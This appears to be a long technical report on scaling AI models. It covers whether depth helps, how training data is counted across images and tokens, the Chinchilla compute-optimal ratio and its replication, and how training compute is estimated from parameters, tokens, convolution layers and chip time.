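Developers haven't converged on a best depth for models of a given size, presumably because depth doesn't make a large difference. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found early evidence for this in 2020, when they trained language models of many shapes and saw that loss depended only weakly on depth and width once size was fixed. Loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. A model with 6 blocks and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 blocks and width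 of 1,600.

Loss falls slowly as models grow, so even a 3% difference is meaningful. The same team estimated that a 3% improvement takes about 1.5 times as many parameters. The eightfold difference in depth therefore mattered, but a forecaster who treated it as an eightfold difference in size would have greatly overestimated its effect.

In the same year, Yoav Levine and colleagues proposed a theory that adding blocks beats adding width only up to a threshold depth, which rises with the logarithm of the width. They tested it on transformers with 6 to 48 blocks. Extrapolating well beyond that range, they concluded that GPT-3 was too deep for its size and that a model with a trillion parameters should have a width of about 30,000. The formula above gives such a model about 93 blocks, slightly fewer than GPT-3 has, despite nearly six times as many parameters. Developers did stop adding depth,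 but instead of widening their models as Levine and colleagues advised, they put the extra parameters into experts, which the theory doesn't cover.

Both results concern standard transformers, and Wang and colleagues tested whether they hold when the shortcuts change. They trained models of about 400 million parameters in seven shapes, from 16 blocks of width 1,216 to 70 blocks of width 640, each on about 8 billion tokens. They tuned the size of the training steps separately for each of ten designs. Two designs, hyper-connections and full attention residuals, clearly benefited from depth. Hyper-connections replace the single shortcut with several parallel ones and learn how to mix them. Full attention residuals let each sub-layer take a learned mixture of the outputs of all earlier sub-layers.

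| Design | Loss, 16 blocks | Loss, 32 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 |

Both new designs were still improving at 70 blocks. The gains are modest, since a 0.03 drop in loss raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 3%. Deeper models also do more arithmetic at the same size, because part of the computation in attention grows with blocks × width. Processing 4,096 tokens took about 3.0 trillion FLOP with the shallowest shape and 4.4 trillion with the deepest, so part of the improvement came from extra computation. At 1.6 billion parameters, deeper shapes still did better with full attention residuals, but hyper-connections showed no clear trend.

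These shortcuts may not explain the 93 blocks of Kimi K3, which uses a version that needs fewer computing resources. It divides the blocks into eight groups and mostly mixes the groups' combined outputs. In Wang and colleagues' tests, that version did best at 20 blocks and got worse by 32. They traced a possible cause to the first group, where the mixture gave almost no weight to the blocks' own outputs and kept returning to the original input. In the 32-block model, this affected the first eight blocks. DeepSeek-V4 uses a constrained form of hyper-connections, which DeepSeek-AI chose for stable training, and in the same tests that form did best at 24 blocks. The experiments show that better shortcuts can make depth useful again, but they don't show that the largest models have achieved this.

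### Whether models use all their blocks

In a standard transformer, later blocks tend to have less influence because each block adds its output to a running total that grows with depth. If the outputs were of equal size and pointed in unrelated directions, the total's length would grow with the square root of the number of blocks, and the hundredth block's output would be only a tenth as long as the total.

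In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Róbert Csordás and colleagues studied how open models, including the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, use their blocks. Blocks in the second half contributed much less than those in the first, and skipping one of them had less effect on later computation. The researchers also trained simple linear maps between a shallow model and a deeper one. Blocks at the same relative position matched best, so a block a quarter of the way up one model best matched a block a quarter of the way up the other. This suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more steps. If it had used the extra blocks for new kinds of computation, its last blocks should have had no good match in the shallow model.

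Wang and colleagues ran related tests on their own 32-block models, excluding the first quarter of the blocks from the tests because early blocks matter in nearly every design. When they skipped one block, the contribution of a later block changed by more than 45% in about 1% of pairs in the standard design, 7% with hyper-connections and 16% with full attention residuals. Swapping two blocks changed the loss by more than 15% in 8% of pairs in the standard design, 35% with hyper-connections and 46% with full attention residuals. Later blocks in the standard design seem to be largely interchangeable. Even in the hyper-connection model, removing a single block usually did little harm to the score on a science quiz, so a block can affect later blocks without being essential.

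Blocks can also counteract each other's contributions. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the contributions of neighbouring blocks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two contributions point the same way, 0 when their directions are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average for neighbours was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. In a model of width 4,096, chance alone would almost never produce a value below −0.1. The pattern was absent early in training and appeared later. When the researchers changed the strength of one block's contribution, the next block's correction changed to match.

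Two contributions of equal length with a similarity of −0.2 add up to a total only about 11% shorter than two unrelated ones would, so the pattern does not mean that half the blocks are wasted. Patrawala and colleagues interpret it as a useful division of labour, in which one block adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. If they are right, some of a model's depth is used for checking. Either way, counting blocks overstates how many separate steps of new work a model performs.

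Results from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, suggest that adding layers may still improve models. Networks in that field typically had two to five layers when the 2025 paper *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* reported results with up to 1,024. Its networks controlled simulated robots and learned to reach goals without rewards or demonstrations. Performance rose between 2-fold and 50-fold, depending on the task, and some behaviours appeared only beyond a certain depth. The paper counts individual layers with weights, so 1,024 layers correspond to around 256 transformer blocks, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B has. However, the field started from networks shallower than AlexNet, and image models had also improved greatly when researchers added layers to networks of similar depth.

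### Models that reuse their blocks

Looped models separate two quantities that are the same in an ordinary transformer: the blocks a model stores and the blocks a signal passes through. A looped model sends its signal through the same blocks several times, so it gains depth without gaining parameters. Jonas Geiping and colleagues released one in 2025 with 3.5 billion parameters and eight stored blocks. Two blocks process the input, four form the loop, and two produce the output. With 32 turns of the loop, the executed depth is:

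2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 blocks

With 132 executed blocks, the model is deeper than Llama 3.1 405B but has less than 1% of its parameters. The executed depth isn't fixed, because the user can change the number of times the loop runs after training. Anyone compiling a dataset with a single column for depth would have to choose between the 8 stored blocks and the 132 executed ones. The stored count is the right input for estimating parameters, since entering 132 in the size formula would overstate them more than 16-fold. Estimates of computation need the executed count, because the arithmetic is repeated each time the loop runs.

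## Counting training data, from a million images to tens of trillions of tokens

AlexNet was trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. The ratio between these numbers, about 26 million, doesn't measure growth because a photograph and a token, which is a piece of a word, are different units. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) states that dataset sizes can be compared directly only within one domain, such as images or text.

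Even within text, the unit varies. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* counts images for image classifiers, captions for captioning models, and words for language models, but developers nearly always report tokens. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so a text's token count is about a third higher than its word count. The database mixes the two units in the same column. It lists 1.5 trillion datapoints for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and 2.0 trillion for the 70-billion one, though Meta trained both on 2 trillion tokens. The lower figure is almost certainly in words, since it is exactly three-quarters of the higher one.

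Tokens aren't a fixed unit either. Each developer chooses a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and some cut more finely than others. The South Korean model in *Motif 3* (2026) has a tokenizer that can merge several words into one token. The model's 12.5 trillion training tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers tried. A 20% gap hardly matters over a decade of growth, but it matters a good deal when comparing this year's largest dataset with last year's.

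### Distinct examples and examples seen

Unlike D, the number of examples seen counts an example again each time training returns to it:

examples seen = distinct examples × passes over the data

AlexNet was trained for about 90 passes over its 1.28 million images, or roughly 115 million images counting repeats. For text, GPT-3 is a good model for counting data with and without repeats, because OpenAI published the size of each part of its corpus and how many times training went through it.

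| Part of the GPT-3 corpus | Tokens | Passes | Distinct tokens seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 410 billion | 0.44 | 180 billion |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 19 billion | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books, first set | 12 billion | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Books, second set | 55 billion | 0.43 | 24 billion |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3.4 | 3 billion |
| Total | 499 billion | | 238 billion |

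OpenAI trained the model on its most trusted sources several times and left more than half of the bulk web pages unused. The model saw 300 billion tokens, of which about 238 billion were distinct. Epoch AI's list gives 370 billion, which roughly matches the whole corpus converted to words (499 billion tokens × 0.75 words per token = 374 billion words). Four defensible figures for one well-documented model therefore differ by as much as a factor of two.

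Duplicates also make it unclear which tokens count as distinct. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained its Pythia models on about 300 billion tokens from a collection called the Pile. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) notes that this is just under one pass over the original Pile, or about one and a half passes over a version without duplicates, which has 207 billion tokens. By the usual rule, D is 300 billion for the original and 207 billion for the version without duplicates. But most of the difference is repeated text, and a model that makes one pass over the original still reads some documents many times.

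Estimating computation requires the number of examples seen, since a repeated example takes as much arithmetic as a new one, while predicting whether developers will run out of text requires the number of distinct examples. Converting between the two requires the number of passes over the data, which Epoch AI's *Records* gives for only 809 of 3,731 models. Assuming a single pass for the rest is reasonable for recent language models but badly wrong for older image models.

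### Raw text, synthetic text and later training

Dataset size normally means the amount of data left after filtering, which removes most web text. For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 570 gigabytes, just over 1%. Epoch AI estimates that Common Crawl now holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, so counting raw text would make every developer's dataset look enormous. Some developers now also filter out machine-generated text, because models can deteriorate when they train on too much of it. DeepSeek-AI, for example, removes pages that software has generated in bulk from templates.

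Developers also use models to write training text on purpose. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and gives an unusually full account of their data. Their main training corpus has 22 trillion tokens, and about 10 trillion of those are synthetic, meaning that a model wrote them. The synthetic text includes worked solutions, rewritten documents and dialogues. The largest of the six was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in its main training, then on about 1.9 trillion carefully chosen ones. It was then fine-tuned on another 330 billion tokens of demonstrations of the behaviour its developers wanted. A count of its training data could fairly be 15.1, 17.0 or 17.3 trillion tokens, depending on which stages are included.

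Synthetic text belongs in the count because the model learns from it, but it weakens the idea that each token is a separate piece of evidence about the world. A rewritten encyclopedia article contains new tokens but few new facts. Training on rewritten text can still work better than repeating the original. While preparing its Kimi K2 model, Moonshot AI compared ten passes over a set of original texts with a single pass over ten rewordings of each. Training on the rewordings produced 29% correct answers on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 24% for the repeated originals. The reworded dataset is ten times larger than the original when counted in distinct tokens, although the two contain about the same information.

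Token counts are least suited to reinforcement learning, where the developers supply the tasks and the model generates most of the tokens. In K2-Horizon's version, the model attempts tasks in a sandbox or with a search engine, a checking program scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Published token counts generally leave this stage out, so D describes a shrinking share of training wherever reinforcement learning is growing. For tracking a trend, it is cleanest to count the tokens of main training, including synthetic ones, and list the later stages in separate columns.

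### Images, from a million to 100 billion

Image datasets stayed near AlexNet's size for several years, partly because people had to check the labels. Google avoided manual checking with JFT-300M, an internal collection of 300 million images that software labeled using web signals. About a fifth of the labels were wrong. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Chen Sun and colleagues trained networks on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million of these images and tested them on other tasks, such as finding objects in photographs. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images. Going from 10 to 100 million therefore helps about as much as going from 100 million to a billion, which requires adding ten times as many images.

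Accuracy was still improving at 300 million images, despite the bad labels, but the gains were small for the amount of data added. JFT-300M has over 200 times as many images as the ImageNet contest, yet training on it first raised a 101-layer ResNet's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet only from 77.5% to 79.2%. In object detection, the deeper network gained more from the larger dataset, which added about 3 points for a 152-layer network and less than 2 for a 50-layer one.

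OpenAI's CLIP, published in January 2021, learned without category labels from 400 million pairs of an image and the text that accompanied it online. It was trained to match each image to its own text among thousands of others. Its training data is counted in pairs, each of which carries more information than a photograph with one of 1,000 labels.

The largest experiment so far comes from Google DeepMind. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Xiao Wang and colleagues collected 100 billion image-text pairs and drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. Models trained on each set processed the same total number of pairs, so those on the smaller sets repeated their data more often. This separates the value of new examples from the value of longer training, which most comparisons of dataset size mix together.

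Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs improved results very little on standard benchmarks, such as ImageNet classification and matching photographs to captions. It helped more with material those benchmarks mostly leave out. One model's accuracy rose by nearly 6 percentage points on Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from rich and poor homes around the world, and results improved for languages with little text online. Filtering the pairs for quality, which normally helps on standard benchmarks, reduced the data's cultural variety. Whether more image data still helps therefore depends on which images a user cares about.

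| Image data | Year | Distinct examples | Passes | Examples seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest, AlexNet | 2012 | 1.28 million | 90 | 115 million |
| JFT-300M | 2017 | 300 million | 4 | 1.2 billion |
| CLIP | 2021 | 400 million | 32 | 12.8 billion |
| Google's 100 billion pairs | 2025 | 100 billion | 1 | 100 billion |

The number of distinct training examples grew 78,000-fold over these 13 years, but the number of examples seen during training, counting repeats, grew only about 870-fold because developers replaced repetition with new material. A forecaster who used the first growth rate to project computation would overestimate it by a factor of 90.

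### Text, from GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V4

Text avoids the labelling problem because the next token serves as the label. In the table below, the figures up to Qwen3 come from Epoch AI's list, except GPT-3's, which is the number of tokens processed during training. Later figures come mostly from developers' reports, including *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). GLM-5's comes from a newsletter, Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026).

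| Model | Date | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.3 trillion |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 0.3 trillion |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 2 trillion |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
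| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion |
| Instella-MoE | September 2026 | 7.1 trillion |
| K2-Horizon 32B | November 2026 | 22 trillion |

For nearly two years after GPT-3, developers concentrated on adding parameters. Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing model of October 2021 had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but was trained on just 0.27 trillion tokens. The token count then rose 50-fold in a little over two years, from Gopher to Llama 3. Plenty of text had been available all along, and GPT-3 was trained on less than half of its own corpus. Developers began training on more text after the advice about how to use a fixed amount of computation changed in 2022.

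### The Chinchilla experiment

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on fewer tokens or a smaller one on more, because training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. In 2020, Kaplan's team at OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows with the 0.73 power of compute and the best amount of data with only the 0.27 power. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as many tokens.

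Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found otherwise in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best way to split compute between model size and training data.

They began by training each of a range of sizes for several different lengths of time, and noting which model had the lowest loss at each level of computation. Next, they fixed nine budgets and varied model size within each. Loss plotted against size made a valley: models that were too small lacked capacity, and models that were too large ran out of budget before they had seen enough text. The bottom of the valley marked the best size. Finally, they fitted a formula to the whole set of runs:

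loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict text completely. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for finite data. The fit determines the constants A, B, α and β.

All three methods suggested that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly with the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, a model should have about 3.2 times as many parameters and train on about 3.2 times as many tokens. At the budgets they studied, the best ratio was around 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two. Part of the disagreement with Kaplan's team came from the schedule for reducing the size of training steps. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of different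 lengths, which made shorter runs look worse than they were.

They tested the advice by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. On a broad exam of school and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60%. The comparison wasn't perfect, because the team had also changed the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. But it is hard to attribute a 7-point gain from a model a quarter of the size to that change. The smaller model also costs about a quarter as much to run.

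### The replication

The published fit from one of the three methods was flawed. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data for about 240 of the runs from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula. The original constants described these runs poorly, and the stated uncertainty was far too small. Intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. A member of the original team later traced the problem to the fitting software, which had stopped before it reached the best answer.

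The new fit was:

loss = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

At Chinchilla's compute budget, the constants as originally printed imply an optimum of about 93 tokens per parameter. The refitted constants imply 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods and with the model DeepMind built. The replication therefore strengthened the original conclusion, even though it rejected the printed constants.

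The best number of tokens per parameter depends on the text, the architecture and the compute budget, so 20 isn't right for every model. Meta ran its own experiments for Llama 3.1 and projected an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for its largest run, or 41 tokens per parameter.

### Training past the Chinchilla ratio

The Chinchilla ratio minimises the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, but doesn't account for the compute needed to run it afterwards. A company with millions of users may spend more on running a model than on training it, and running costs depend on the model's size, not the amount of training data. Meta gave this reason in February 2023 for training one of its first LLaMA models, with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, seven times the Chinchilla ratio.

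The refitted formula gives an idea of the price. Take the 73-billion-parameter optimum and halve the model. To reach the same loss, it needs about 3.4 trillion tokens, 2.5 times as many. Training takes 26% more computation, and every token that the model later processes costs half as much. For a widely used model that is an easy choice. Halving the size again is less attractive: the model would need about 24 trillion tokens and 4.5 times the original training computation. (These figures stretch the formula well beyond the 500 billion tokens of the longest runs behind it, so they are rough.)

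Developers have gone much further than this with their smallest models.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens seen | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA 7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 140 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 22 trillion | 680 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 22 trillion | 5,800 |

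The 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model is meant for laptops and other consumer hardware, which strictly limits its size. It was trained at 290 times the Chinchilla ratio, about as far from the compute-optimal point as anyone would want to go. Its developers also had the corpus already, so using all of it required only computation.

The ratio of tokens to parameters is ambiguous for mixtures of experts, because it can count all parameters or only those active for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 21 tokens for each of its 1.6 trillion parameters, almost exactly the Chinchilla figure, but 670 for each active parameter. K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter standard model and 36-billion-parameter mixture of experts were trained on the same data. The mixture nearly matches the standard model while activating one-seventh as many parameters per token. Inactive parameters evidently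 contribute something, so a ratio based on active parameters alone would exaggerate how overtrained such a model is. Neither ratio can safely be compared with the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind measured in models without experts.

Forecasters can no longer reliably infer how much data a model was trained on from its size. In 2022 it looked possible to estimate the number of training tokens by multiplying the number of parameters by 20. For the models in the table since then, that estimate would be too low by a factor of 7 to 290.

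### Whether the counts have flattened since Qwen3

Qwen3's count of 36 trillion tokens, from April 2025, still appears to be the largest that a developer has published for a text-only model. Meta's model card for Llama 4 Scout, from the same month, gives about 40 trillion, but that includes images as well as text. Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7 times larger each year. At that pace, the record would have reached about 130 trillion by April 2026 and over 250 trillion by November. The published count that has come closest to Qwen3's since its release is DeepSeek's 33 trillion.

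One entry in Epoch AI's list seems to contradict this. It gives OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, 150 trillion datapoints, but OpenAI said only that it trained the model on trillions of tokens. The entry looks like a back-calculation, because it is close to the model's estimated training compute divided by the arithmetic needed per token. Such a calculation would wrongly treat all of the compute, including reinforcement learning, as training on new text. The list gives the smaller gpt-oss-20b 23 trillion datapoints, and a sixfold difference in data between two models from the same family would be odd. The 150 trillion figure is too doubtful to base the trend on.

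Token counts have kept rising within model families. DeepSeek went from about 15 trillion tokens for V3 to 33 trillion for V4-Pro in 16 months, and z.AI went from 23 trillion for GLM-4.5 to 28.5 trillion for GLM-5. Kimi K2.5 was trained on about 15 trillion mixed text and image tokens, according to Recode China AI. It started from Kimi K2, so its total is roughly 30 trillion. These developers are catching up to the level Alibaba reached in 2025, but none has exceeded it. The 2026 models with much lower counts, such as Instella-MoE, come from smaller projects and are weak evidence of the upper limit.

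Scarcity is one possible reason for a ceiling. In *Kimi K2*, Moonshot AI cites the "increasingly limited availability of high-quality human data" as grounds for getting more out of each token. Developers may also be spending their additional computation on reinforcement learning, which these counts don't include. The published record was also nearly flat from 2020 to early 2022, when text was plentiful but developers underestimated how much of it to use. Nineteen months without a new record is therefore not enough evidence to tell whether data is short or developers have changed strategy.

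The larger problem is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't give token counts for their current flagship models. OpenAI stopped describing its training data with GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI lists 4.9 trillion datapoints for GPT-4, but its *Estimation* explains that even the compute figure for that model relies on secondhand reporting. Some developers who release their models' weights are starting to withhold totals too. Moonshot AI gave a token total for Kimi K2 but not for K3. DeepSeek still gives a total but, as The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* points out, names no specific datasets, so outsiders can't check how much of the 33 trillion is distinct. Published counts have flattened, but they now come mostly from developers with less computing power than the leaders.

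## Working out training compute from model size and data

Anyone who knows how many parameters a language model has and how many tokens it saw in training can estimate its training compute with one line of arithmetic:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

If the training run goes over its text several times, D has to include the repeats. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, their OpenAI study of model size and loss, and most later estimates for language models start from it.

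### Where the six comes from

In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token by doing one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP per parameter.

In the backward pass, the software works from the last layer to the first. At each layer, it calculates gradients for the weights, which it uses to adjust them, and gradients for the inputs, which it uses to continue the calculation in the layer before. Each set of gradients takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter and brings the total to 6. Adjusting the weights adds almost no arithmetic, because it happens only once per batch and batches are huge. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a maximum of 94.4 million tokens per batch for V4-Pro.

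For GPT-3, the formula gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP (10²³ is a 1 followed by 23 zeros). OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes the same calculation, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³. Published figures for DeepMind's Gopher agree less closely. *Emergent Abilities* lists 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP, while Epoch AI lists 6.3 × 10²³, 15% more, even though it counts fewer training tokens.

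The formula is also useful for finding misprints. A table in DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) lists 1.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 175 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.26 × 10²⁵, so the printed exponent is too low by one.

### Depth, context length and token tables

Depth affects this estimate only through N. In a standard transformer N is about 12 × blocks × width², so:

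C ≈ 72 × blocks × width² × D

This formula gives the same training compute for the two equal-sized models compared earlier, one with 24 blocks of width 1,024 and the other with 96 blocks of width 512, when they train on the same text. A forecaster who knows N therefore doesn't need to know the depth to estimate training compute.

That's only approximately true, because attention also does some arithmetic that involves no weights. It compares each token with earlier ones in the context, the stretch of text that the model can look back over. Kaplan and colleagues put the forward pass at:

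FLOP per token ≈ 2 × N + 2 × blocks × context × width

Dividing the second term by the first gives context ÷ (12 × width). GPT-3 has a context of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, so attention adds 1.4%. At the same width and a context of a million tokens, attention would take 6.8 times as much arithmetic as the weights. The attention term also makes compute depend slightly on depth. With a context of 1,024 tokens, it adds 8% for the 24-block model above and 17% for the 96-block one.

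DeepSeek-V4-Pro can handle a million tokens, but DeepSeek-AI began training it on sequences of about 4,000 and lengthened them in stages. The model also compresses earlier text, and at a million tokens it needs only 27% of the arithmetic per token that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. The simple formula therefore underestimates V4-Pro's training compute by much less than it would for a model trained with standard attention on million-token sequences. DeepSeek-AI doesn't say how many tokens it used at each length, so outsiders can't calculate the difference.

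For small models, it matters whether N includes the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. Looking up a token takes no arithmetic, but scoring every possible next token takes 2 FLOP for each weight in the output table. Kaplan and colleagues left these tables out of N. In a model with 12 blocks of width 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257, the output table has 39 million weights and the blocks have 85 million, so leaving out the table lowers the compute estimate by about 30%. For GPT-3, the difference is under half a percent. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) cites this choice as one of the main reasons Kaplan's team and DeepMind's disagreed about how fast models should grow.

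### Active parameters

For a mixture-of-experts model, N should be the number of active parameters, because only these are used to process a given token. Using all 1.6 trillion of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters instead of its 49 billion active ones would make the compute estimate 33 times too high.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens seen | 6 × N × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.15 × 10²³ |
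| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 16 trillion | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Llama 3.1 405B took about four times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though it came out 21 months earlier, has a quarter of the parameters and was trained on half as many tokens. Neither N nor D alone is therefore a reliable guide to compute. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates that Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active ones, took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the 1.7 × 10²⁴ it estimates for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 36 trillion tokens.

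Reinforcement learning, which all of these figures leave out, needs a different count. Generating a token takes a forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes the usual 6. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore uses 8 × N FLOP per generated token, or 10 × N if a reference copy of the model also scores each token. This scoring is a common way to keep the model being trained from drifting too far from the reference copy.

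If a developer used reinforcement learning to train a model of V4-Pro's size on a million tasks, with 16 answers of 10,000 tokens for each task, the model would generate 160 billion tokens. This would take 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used in the main training run. With a hundred times as many tokens, it would take 65%. Forecasters therefore need the token count to judge whether they can ignore reinforcement learning, but developers rarely publish it.

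### AlexNet, layer by layer

The formula fails badly for AlexNet. Entering 61 million parameters and 115 million images, counting repeats, gives 4.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a twelfth of the right answer. Because a convolutional layer reuses its weights across the image, each weight does hundreds or thousands of multiplications per image instead of one. The forward pass through such a layer takes:

FLOP = 2 × output height × output width × filter area × input channels × filters

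The product of the last three factors is the number of weights in the layer, so the only other thing needed is the size of the output.

| Layer | Weights | Output positions | FLOP per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 34,848 | 55 × 55 | 211 million |
| 2, convolutional | 307,200 | 27 × 27 | 448 million |
| 3, convolutional | 884,736 | 13 × 13 | 299 million |
| 4, convolutional | 663,552 | 13 × 13 | 224 million |
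| 5, convolutional | 442,368 | 13 × 13 | 150 million |
| 6, fully connected | 37,748,736 | 1 | 75 million |
| 7, fully connected | 16,777,216 | 1 | 34 million |
| 8, fully connected | 4,096,000 | 1 | 8 million |
| Total | 60,954,656 | | 1,449 million |

AlexNet was split across two chips, so each filter in layers two, four and five receives only half of the previous layer's channels. Counting all of them, an easy mistake, would overstate the total by 57%.

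The backward pass again costs about twice as much as the forward pass, which gives:

1.449 billion × 3 × 1.2 million images × 90 passes ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The more exact figure of 1.28 million images gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis of the compute behind well-known models, also reports 4.7 × 10¹⁷. The factor of 3 is too high for the first layer, which has no earlier layer to send gradients to, but correcting this would lower the total by only 5%.

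AlexNet's convolutional layers do 92% of the arithmetic with 4% of the weights. Krizhevsky's *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (2014) reports that such layers typically account for 90–95% of the computation and about 5% of the parameters. Extra depth in image networks can therefore add a lot of computation without adding parameters. OpenAI estimates that training the 152-layer ResNet took 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 22 times as much as AlexNet, with nearly the same number of parameters. Most of the increase comes from a 16-fold rise in computation per image, and the rest from more passes over the training data (128).

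### A misprinted formula

Epoch AI's database documentation prints a different formula for convolutions, and it doesn't work. It uses the size of the layer's input and the stride, which is the number of pixels a filter moves at each step:

Printed: 2 × height² × width² × channels × filters ÷ stride²

Standard: 2 × height × width × filter area × channels × filters ÷ stride²

The printed formula uses the area of the image where it should use the area of the filter. AlexNet's first layer takes a 224 × 224 image with three channels and has 96 filters of 11 × 11 with a stride of 4. For this layer, the printed formula gives 90.6 billion FLOP, which is 430 times the exact count and over 60 times the compute for the whole network's forward pass. The standard formula gives 219 million, within 4% of the exact count.

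An older guide, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, has the standard formula in its table of layers but uses the faulty one in a worked example. The example combines a convolutional layer with a recurrent one, which processes a sequence step by step. The guide gives a training total of 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly all of it from the convolutional layer. With the standard formula, the recurrent layer needs about eight times as much arithmetic as the convolutional one, and the total is 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 700 times lower. Anyone using either page to estimate compute for an image network should check the result against a published operation count for a similar network.

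### Estimating from chips and time

When a developer doesn't describe the model well enough to count operations, an estimator can start from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI model that generates pictures pixel by pixel. OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work on NVIDIA V100 chips, counting each chip separately. A V100 can do up to 125 trillion FLOP per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so at 30% utilisation:

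2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

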